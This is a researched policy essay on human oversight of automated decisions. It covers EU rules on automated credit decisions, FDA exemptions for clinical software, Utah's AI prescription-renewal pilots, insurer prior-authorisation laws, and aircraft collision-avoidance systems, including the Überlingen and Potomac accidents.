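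The AI Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the rights under Article 22, this right applies even if the decision isn't fully automated, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee review the decision.

The oversight duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The high-risk rules now take effect in December 2027 and August 2028, according to Clubic's *On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage*. The earlier date applies to credit scoring, and the later one to AI built into regulated products.

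### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data and technology. The Commission wanted to reword Article 22 as a statement that automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions, and to make its contract exception easier to use.

The contract exception applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. Under the 2018 guidelines, it isn't necessary if the company could achieve the same goal effectively by less intrusive means. A bank whose employees could assess loan applications may therefore find it hard to rely on the exception. The Commission's change would let the bank rely on it even if a human could have made the decision.

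AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, criticised the plan for making automated decisions easier when the current law generally bans them. The member states' governments also had reservations, and their first draft compromise in the Council of the EU dropped the change to Article 22 altogether. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in *The Digital Omnibus*.

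The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, describes a later, narrower compromise that keeps the prohibition, the wording as a right and all three exceptions. The new material is in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts interpret a law. Under the wording in a May draft (Council of the EU, 2026), a company may automate a decision even though a human could also take it, but should choose the least intrusive method if several automated ones would work equally well.

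This is a smaller change than the Commission wanted, but it could matter a good deal to lenders. It removes the argument that a bank must use human assessors simply because it could. The recital compares one automated method with another, so a human assessment no longer counts as the less intrusive alternative. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention afterwards, so in effect more of the human work would happen after a refusal instead of before it.

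The contract exception would probably help banks more than SCHUFA, which has no contract with the people it scores. SCHUFA might argue that the applicant's contract with the bank is enough, because the exception covers a contract with "a data controller". The CJEU didn't rule on this in OQ's case, where the discussion centred on German law.

The European Parliament must agree to any change. In June 2026, two of its committees published a joint draft that largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had settled their negotiating position on 21 October. Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises that position without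 mentioning Article 22, so it is unclear whether the May wording survived unchanged.

Negotiations between the two sides can start only after Parliament adopts a position. It had not done so by 24 November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Until the two sides agree on a text, the current Article 22 applies, as the Court interpreted it in the SCHUFA case.

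### Green's case against oversight rules

All these rules assume that a person who can overrule the software will do so when she should. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and some require meaningful human input.

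Green argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them, because they defer to software when it is wrong and often make the decision worse when they overrule it. In the emergency-call experiment, for example, clinicians followed a biased model's recommendations. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) gives an example of worse decisions through overruling. Kentucky judges were more likely to overrule a lenient bail recommendation for a Black defendant with a moderate risk score than for a similar white defendant.

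Green also argues that ineffective oversight is itself harmful. An agency can defend its use of a flawed algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision. The human then takes the blame for errors she had little chance of catching, while the vendor and the agency's managers avoid it. Something like this happened in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a defendant objected that a commercial risk score with a secret method had contributed to his sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court addressed doubts about the tool largely by relying on the judge. It allowed judges to keep using such scores as long as the score didn't determine the sentence and came with written warnings.

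Green would replace these policies with oversight of institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Wang and colleagues want to place a similar burden of proof on developers of predictive systems, but Green also requires evidence that human review works.

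The evidence on human reviewers is less one-sided than Green suggests. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff saw a risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit, whereas a loan officer who sees only 85.96% has no other information to check it against.

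Catching errors is also only one reason to involve a person. An applicant who can explain herself may supply facts that no reviewer would have found in the file, and she may reasonably want an answer from someone who can be held responsible. Green's evidence is mostly about officials who supervise a stream of outputs, so it applies less directly to such appeals. It is still evidence against the idea that having someone sign every refusal protects applicants.

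Green's alternative has drawbacks too. Public review before adoption makes sense for a government agency, but it's harder to see how it would work for a bank's lending model. If lawmakers dropped oversight rules and never introduced institutional review, people would have less protection than before. Lawmakers can combine oversight rules with institutional review, and Article 14 partly does this by making developers responsible for making oversight possible. But it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or a way to measure that share.

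Without waiting for a new law on algorithms, a regulator could ask a bank to plant wrong scores among its loan applications and measure how many its loan officers correct. If they correct almost none, the bank has good reason to treat its lending decisions as automated.

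## Clinical software: recommendations, directives and autonomous decisions

A European bank can keep a loan decision outside Article 22 by involving a person in it. Similarly, American companies that sell software to doctors can avoid having it regulated as a medical device if the doctor makes the decision and can check the software's advice.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can count as a device if it helps diagnose or treat disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals information or advice about patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exemption. This guidance isn't binding, but companies use it to judge whether they need to go through the FDA before selling a product.

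### The four criteria for exemption

Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. **Input.** It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. **Information.** It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a treatment guideline.
3. **Support.** It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
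4. **Review.** Its purpose includes enabling her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The input and information criteria restrict the data the software can use. A program may work from a radiologist's written report of a suspicious lesion, but it becomes a device if it examines the scan itself. One blood glucose result is medical information, whereas readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two.

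Under the support criterion, a program may offer a list of treatments, even a ranked one, but it may not give "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", or aim to replace or direct the clinician's judgement. This roughly, but not exactly, separates advice from commands, since a doctor can reject a single suggested diagnosis as freely as the first item on a list. In practice, though, a doctor given a list has to choose between options rather than just agree to one. The criterion covers only advice to professionals, so a program that calculates insulin doses for patients counts as a device.

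To meet the review criterion, the FDA recommends that a company identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. The output should also give the clinician relevant facts about the patient and note any missing data.

Two of the FDA's examples produce the same kind of output but are classified differently because only one lets the doctor look up the reasons for it. Both programs rank approved treatments using a database of clinical studies. The program for cancer drugs gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match her patient, so it is exempt. The program for depression does neither, so it is a device.

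### When only one option is appropriate

Under a strict reading of the support criterion, software that recommends only one treatment fails even when the patient has only one suitable treatment. Adding a worse alternative might let the software pass, which gives companies an odd incentive to include one.

In January 2026, the FDA said it does not intend to enforce its device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. This is known as enforcement discretion. The software still fails the remaining criterion, so the company has no exemption in the statute and relies on the FDA's current policy.

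One example is a program that assigns patients with chronic back pain to a single course of care, such as referral to a spinal surgeon. Another suggests a single diagnosis when the alternatives are very unlikely. A third recommends one specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The antibiotic example is harder to accept, because several antibiotics often suit the same infection. The company will usually be the one to establish that only one option is appropriate, and it has a commercial reason to reach that conclusion.

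Lawyers differed over how much the new guidance changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) described helpful clarifications but no fundamental deregulatory shift, although the FDA's commissioner had presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, considered the changes more than minor and thought it unusual that the FDA had made them without seeking public comment. The four statutory criteria haven't changed, but a company can now bring a product that gives a single recommendation to market much more easily.

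### A risk in future years and a risk in the next 24 hours

In one of the FDA's examples, a program predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack. It uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for this program. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA will oversee it as a device.

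A ten-year risk score and a next-day risk score can use the same inputs, but a doctor has far less time to check the next-day score. If a patient has a 20% risk over ten years, her doctor can read the studies behind the score, repeat the blood pressure measurement and discuss treatment at the next appointment. If the risk is 20% by tomorrow, the doctor has to decide now whether to admit her to hospital. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the review criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the recommendation. It adds that urgency increases automation bias.

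By the same reasoning, software that estimates the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant can go unregulated, while software that predicts death during the operation from near-real-time measurements is regulated. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device even if it uses only ordinary medical records and doesn't name a treatment. A prediction can therefore be regulated more strictly than a recommended treatment plan.

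This has a drawback, since software may be most useful when a doctor has little time to think. The FDA still allows urgent software, but it oversees the product because nobody can properly review individual outputs at the bedside. This division of work seems sensible, provided clinicians do review the outputs of exempt software.

### Being able to check and actually checking

The review criterion doesn't guarantee that they will. It concerns what the software is intended to enable, so a company can meet it by supplying study reports even if no doctor opens them. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests to check whether their design meets the criterion, but it sets no minimum rate for catching errors.

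In several of the experiments described earlier, explanations did little to help people reject wrong advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) found much the same among clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In their study, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. The highlighting could have revealed that the model was relying on something irrelevant, but it didn't reliably lead clinicians to discount the prediction.

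Suppose exempt software gives 10,000 recommendations a year and 200 are wrong. If doctors examine the reasons for one recommendation in five and catch every error when they do, 160 wrong recommendations get through. The FDA has not assessed the software before sale, so the doctors' review is the main safeguard.

There is still a good case for the exemption. Full device regulation could delay simple tools, such as warnings that two drugs interact, and a doctor often knows things about the patient that aren't in the record. Like the staff of the Allegheny County hotline, she may notice, even without reading an explanation, that a recommendation doesn't fit. The exemption would be easier to defend if companies had to measure how often doctors notice this.

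### The American Medical Association's scale

The FDA's criteria separate exempt software from devices. The American Medical Association (AMA) classifies medical AI by how much of the doctor's work it does. Its scale appears in an appendix to CPT, the codes American doctors use for billing.

| Category | What the software does | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects clinically relevant data without analysing it or drawing conclusions | Interprets the data and reports on it |
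| Augmentative | Analyses or quantifies data to produce a clinically meaningful output | Interprets the output and reports on it |
| Autonomous | Interprets data and reaches a clinical conclusion by itself | Has no part in the interpretation |

Software that marks possible lesions on a scan is assistive, and software that calculates a risk score from the scan is augmentative. The AMA divides autonomous software into three further levels:

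- **Level I.** The software offers a diagnosis or options for managing the condition. A physician can contest these and must act to implement them.
- **Level II.** The software initiates the diagnosis or management, with an alert and an opportunity to override it. Implementation may require action by a physician.
- **Level III.** The software initiates management, and a physician must act to contest it.

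"Autonomous" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. At level I, software can diagnose a patient without a doctor checking its interpretation, but a doctor must act before any treatment follows, so the human is in the loop. At level III, treatment begins unless a doctor intervenes, which puts the human on the loop.

### IDx-DR and the missed diagnosis

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and early treatment can prevent blindness. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI system to diagnose the condition. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either detects more than mild retinopathy and recommends seeing an eye specialist, or gives a negative result and recommends returning in 12 months. No eye doctor looks at the photographs. Because the software analyses images,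 it fails the input criterion, so it could not have used the exemption.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten clinics. Clinic staff with no experience of eye imaging took the photographs after a short training course. Certified photographers then took more extensive images, which experts at a specialist reading centre graded without knowing the software's results. The analysis covered the 819 participants who had usable results from both the software and the reading centre.

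| | Result (95% confidence interval) | Target set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of people with more than mild retinopathy whom the software detected | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) | 85% |
| Specificity: share of people without it whom the software correctly cleared | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) | 82.5% |

Both results exceeded their targets, although the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% target. The trial tested the software under realistic conditions and against a demanding standard. It didn't measure whether patients kept their sight, or compare the software with eye doctors examining the same people. Abràmoff founded the company that made IDx-DR, so independent replication is valuable.

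Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 200 have more than mild retinopathy. At the trial's rates, the software would detect about 174 of them and miss 26. It would also refer about 74 of the 800 people who don't have the condition.

The software requires a human to act only when its result is positive. A positive result fits level I of the AMA's scale, because somebody must arrange the referral. The specialist who then examines the patient will usually discover if the software was wrong. A negative result is closer to level III, because it takes effect without anyone acting, and the 26 patients with missed disease go home for a year unless someone contests it.

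A primary care doctor who can't read retinal photographs can't usefully check IDx-DR's diagnoses. The company that made the system accepted liability for them and took out malpractice insurance. In 2019, the AMA adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. The doctor remains responsible for offering the test to suitable patients and following up on referrals. This division of responsibility avoids the blame-shifting that Green criticised in government algorithms.

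### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

IDx-DR diagnoses a condition but doesn't treat it. In January 2026, Utah began testing Doctronic's AI system, which renews existing prescriptions and may eventually authorise treatment without a doctor's prior review. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

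A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. The patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. If the system determines that a renewal is appropriate, it can authorise a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Complex or conflicting cases go to a physician, and the patient can ask for one at any point.

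The original list had 192 drugs. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) names high blood pressure, diabetes and depression among the conditions they treat. The list also includes contraceptives, vitamins and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, but no controlled substances. The state later removed butalbital, a headache medicine, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

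Under the agreement, physicians' involvement decreases in three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A sample of 5–10% each month |

On the AMA's scale, the system moves from level I in phase 1 to level III in phase 2. A pharmacist still handles the order before the patient gets the drug. The company must label AI renewals as such, and a pharmacist who doubts one can send it to a Doctronic physician.

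The first 250 patients were a small sample, averaging about 1.3 patients for each of the 192 drugs. Even if physicians found no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 120 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later adopted a stricter rule, under which each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. This is a clear improvement, but 250 cases are still too few to detect rare harms.

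### What the first results measure

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported the results of the first five months, when physicians were reviewing every case. For every 100 requests, the figures work out roughly as follows:

- The AI recommended renewal in 72 cases. The first physician agreed in about 66 of them and wanted more information in the other 6.
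- It escalated 28 cases. Physicians agreed with about 19 of those decisions and considered the other 9 too cautious.

A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate. This method somewhat favors the system, because a second opinion could only turn a disagreement into an agreement. Nobody reports asking a second physician to check the renewals that the first had accepted. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, provides a fairer comparison, reporting that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

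The physicians could also agree with the AI and be wrong, because they judged each renewal on the information it had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention one, the physician could make the same mistake. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. If physicians found nearly a third of escalations overcautious, approving more requests may help patients. But a lower approval threshold would probably also let through more bad renewals, and the phase 1 agreement rates would then apply to an earlier version of the system.

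There is little evidence yet about patients' health. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought its safeguards substantially limited the risk to typical users.

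### Objections to the pilot

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says the programme was already operating safely because a physician was reviewing every renewal. This is a reasonable answer about phase 1, but it doesn't answer the objection to later phases, because the pilot is meant to test whether the state can remove that review.

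Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, objects that renewals require clinical judgement. He says in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that if a patient mentioned a headache or a rash, a clinician would consider whether the drug had caused it. Doctronic's system does ask about new symptoms, but it depends on the patient's account and can't examine her.

The patient's own doctor may also not know about the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't alert the original prescriber, though it adds the renewal to the Surescripts record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, and the state's slides for the board list better use of health records among the improvements. Access to the record seems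 more valuable than another signature, because a reviewer who has it can notice things the AI missed.

These objections have to be weighed against how doctors renew prescriptions now. Doctronic points out in its proposal that doctors often renew them without speaking to the patient. Patients can also go without their medicine while they wait for a doctor. If the usual human review is brief and causes delays, the AI could be an improvement without matching an ideal consultation. A fair test would compare patients' health under the two arrangements, which agreement rates don't measure.

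Responsibility is less clear than with IDx-DR. Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, the company must carry malpractice insurance or insure itself, and patients keep their right to sue. But under the agreement, the state also promises not to discipline a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who relies on the AI. After phase 1, her name may therefore appear on a prescription she has never seen. A pharmacist or patient can trace the prescription to her, but her name doesn't show that anyone exercised medical judgement in that case.

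Utah can waive only its own rules. Software that authorises a renewal before a clinician reviews it does not appear to meet the FDA's support and review criteria. However, the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a later Utah pilot that goes further, in which software from Nolla Health diagnoses acne and writes the first prescription, choosing from eight creams and gels. Physicians review prescriptions before they are issued for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then check at least 10% a month. The state's published conditions for reducing oversight include at least 95% agreement with physicians and stopping every case that the rules exclude. Doctronic's proposal also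 lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark, but sets no minimum. A numerical requirement makes it harder for a company to move to lighter oversight just because it has processed enough cases.

### Why software may approve coverage but not deny it

Many American insurers require prior authorisation, meaning they must agree to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. Some laws let software approve these requests but require a clinician for a denial.

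California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or changing care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue may make that decision. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly". In Medicare Advantage, the private version of public insurance for older Americans, a health professional with relevant expertise must review a denial based on medical necessity. None of these rules requires a similar review before an approval.

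It makes sense to treat approvals and denials differently because mistakes in each do different amounts of harm. Suppose the software is wrong in 2% of its approvals and 2% of its denials. A wrong approval costs the insurer $800, while a wrong denial causes harm equivalent to $20,000. A clinician's review costs $30, catches half the errors and never reverses a correct decision. Reviewing an approval prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $800 = $8, less than the review costs, while reviewing a denial prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $200.

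The insurer also has the data and the motive to find wrong approvals, because it pays for them. A patient with a wrong denial has to appeal, and few do. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, and patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of those denials. Insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that are wrong may be lower, but the reversal rate suggests that many people who don't appeal would have won.

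Approving a treatment usually means agreeing with the clinician who examined the patient and ordered it. Denying it overrules that clinician, so it is reasonable to require a second clinician to take responsibility for the denial.

A human should review the outcome whose errors do the most harm and are least likely to be noticed otherwise. That outcome can be an approval. Wrongly approving a blood thinner can cause bleeding, which is why Utah's pilot began with physicians reviewing renewals before they reached the pharmacy. With IDx-DR, the patients the software clears are the ones who most need a second check.

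Requiring a clinician's approval may still achieve little. ProPublica reported in 2023, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, that the insurer's software flagged claims that didn't match its criteria and passed them to doctors, who signed the denials in batches. Over two months, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine procedures. A rule that only a clinician may deny a claim would not have stopped this, because a doctor signed every denial.

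## Aircraft collision avoidance: commands the pilot must follow

An airline pilot who receives a collision-avoidance command is supposed to follow it at once, even if an air traffic controller has just told her to do the opposite, unlike the Cigna doctors, who were supposed to judge each claim before signing a denial.

The command comes from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS II, the version on large airliners, follows fixed rules and works independently of controllers on the ground. It is a last resort when controllers and pilots have failed to keep two aircraft apart.

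### A warning, then a command

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically. It uses the replies to work out how far away each aircraft is and how fast the gap is closing. Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have about 30 seconds until they meet. TCAS also calculates the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, and alerts the pilots when both times fall below set thresholds.

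The first alert is usually a **traffic advisory**. A voice says "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol changes on the display. This output is descriptive, although a forecast triggers it. It points out an aircraft for the pilots to look for. Pilots must not leave their assigned path because of a traffic advisory alone.

If the danger grows, TCAS II issues a **resolution advisory**, such as "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend". Despite its name, the advisory is a command. The pilot flying should disconnect the autopilot and begin the manoeuvre within five seconds.

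The warning times depend on altitude. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives these thresholds in its 2011 introduction to the system:

| Aircraft's altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 20 seconds | None |
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
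| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Above 20,000 ft | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |

If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two systems coordinate. The first to detect a threat chooses a direction, say up, and sends the other a message that restricts it to down. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft whose transponder has the higher identification number switches.

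### Why checking the command can make matters worse

Suppose two aircraft are level at 8,000 feet and on course to collide in 25 seconds. TCAS commands one pilot to climb. If she responds after five seconds, at the rate TCAS assumes, she gains about 460 feet before they meet. If she first spends ten more seconds looking for the other aircraft, she gains only about 210 feet, which is less than the minimum 350 feet of separation TCAS is designed to provide at this altitude. In the formula for when to ask a reviewer, delay counts against asking, and here a few seconds of delay can remove most of the benefit.

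Acting on independent judgement is even riskier when the two aircraft receive coordinated commands. If one aircraft climbs 400 feet and the other descends 400 feet, they pass 800 feet apart. If one crew ignores its command and stays level, the aircraft pass 400 feet apart. If that crew does the opposite of its command, both aircraft climb or both descend, and they may still collide. A pilot's choice of direction may be reasonable if the other aircraft stays level, but she can't tell what its crew is about to do.

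Pilots may still decline a command if following it would endanger the flight, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. If they decline, they take responsibility for the separation, and they must not manoeuvre against the command. This distinction is sensible because a crew that stays level loses its own half of the planned separation, but going the wrong way can cancel the other crew's half as well.

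### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling the traffic alone at two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled part of the system that should have warned him of conflicts, and he noticed the conflict between these two jets less than a minute before they collided.

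| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly | |
| About 36 | The crew begins to descend; TCAS commands a climb | TCAS commands a descent, and the crew obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
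| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

One of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that the system said "climb", and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed each of the system's commands. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* quotes the investigators' finding that the Boeing was descending at about 2,600 feet per minute ten seconds after the command to descend faster. About two seconds before the collision, its crew pushed the control column fully forward. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft, according to the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account.

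The controller's instruction would probably have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, but he didn't know that TCAS had told the Boeing to descend. TCAS had no access to his instruction to the Tupolev, and its rules for reversing a command didn't cover two aircraft descending together. The Tupolev's crew received commands from both the controller and TCAS, and each source looked sound from the cockpit.

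The rules gave the pilots poor guidance on whether to follow the controller or TCAS. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid, but it also forbade manoeuvres against a TCAS command. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the German investigators found the international rules ambiguous, which had led regulators and manufacturers to interpret them differently. The investigators also criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, for its training and safety management. According to FlightGlobal, they concluded that the only procedure TCAS allows after a resolution advisory is that pilots must follow it, even if that means departing from a controller's instructions.

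In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, stated explicitly that when a resolution advisory conflicts with a controller's instruction, the pilot is to follow the advisory. In the United States, a controller who learns that a crew is responding to an advisory must not issue a contrary instruction, and is not responsible for keeping that aircraft at the standard distance from others until the manoeuvre is over.

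Giving priority to the controller would also have removed the ambiguity. But TCAS commands a manoeuvre only when aircraft are already dangerously close, often because the controller has missed something or acted too late. TCAS also exchanges messages with the other aircraft every second, whereas the controller has to speak to each crew in turn over the radio.

The software changed too, and a later version, 7.1, can reverse its commands when both aircraft are climbing or descending together because one crew isn't following its advisory. Pilots must still follow the commands, but the system now depends less on their doing so.

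### How often pilots comply

Many pilots did not fully comply with TCAS commands in the Boston-area radar data that Kuchar and Drumm reported in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007). Only 13% responded as quickly and strongly as TCAS's designers assumed. Another 63% moved in the right direction, but later or more gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction. Some of that last group had probably seen the other aircraft and judged the commanded manoeuvre unnecessary. These data are old and cover one region, so they don't give a current worldwide rate.

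Compliance also depends on the command. The FAA found that pilots did not follow most initial advisories to reverse direction, such as a command to climb while descending. When two aircraft are converging vertically, Version 7.0 therefore often first issues commands to climb or descend more slowly, which is closer to what the pilots already intend.

Some pilots misunderstood "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant that they should climb or descend more slowly, and climbed or descended faster instead. Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off". In the emergency-call experiment, a flag left people freer to reject a biased model's suggestion, but a command that pilots must follow in seconds should not leave room for interpretation.

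According to the FAA, improved software and training have since greatly reduced non-compliance, and wrong-direction responses are now rarely reported. It says most failures to respond occur when pilots can see the other aircraft or are making visual approaches to parallel runways. It gives no overall rate, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

### A warning without a command over Washington

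On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), that the jet's TCAS worked as designed.

About 20 seconds before the collision, the jet's crew heard the warning "Traffic, traffic". The jet was turning towards the runway in the dark at a height of 448 feet, about a nautical mile from the helicopter. The pilots didn't acknowledge the warning aloud or discuss looking for the helicopter. They were busy with a demanding approach, and the warning didn't include the helicopter's position, so they would have had to check the display to know where to look. They didn't notice the helicopter until about one second before impact.

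No command followed, because TCAS II blocks all resolution advisories below about 900 feet during a descent. The crew had also been trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The pilots therefore had to find the helicopter and judge the danger themselves, with little time to do so.

The helicopter had no TCAS. Its pilots carried tablets with an app that could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision, but the tablets' sound didn't reach their helmets and they probably weren't looking at the screens. The controller asked the helicopter's crew whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. The crew missed part of that instruction because one of the pilots was pressing the transmit switch. The controller never gave the jet's crew a traffic advisory about the helicopter, as the NTSB (2026) noted in a presentation on human performance.

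The NTSB blamed the accident chiefly on a helicopter route that ran too close to the runway approach, failures to act on known risks, and too much reliance on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. It considered the limits of the alerting systems a contributing factor.

TCAS blocks commands near the ground to reduce false alarms. When engineers set the altitude limits, aircraft waiting to take off could trigger commands in landing aircraft. Modern transponders can report that an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limits. In simulations of the accident, a newer system that could issue commands down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near-collision by more than 90%.

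This figure depends on pilots obeying the command, which the NTSB considered probable given the airline's training. It also comes from one set of circumstances and doesn't measure how many unnecessary commands a lower limit would cause elsewhere. Between October 2021 and December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. If a system often told pilots to abandon safe landings, they might stop obeying it. The FAA and the airlines turned down earlier collision-avoidance systems because frequent false alarms would have undermined crews' trust.

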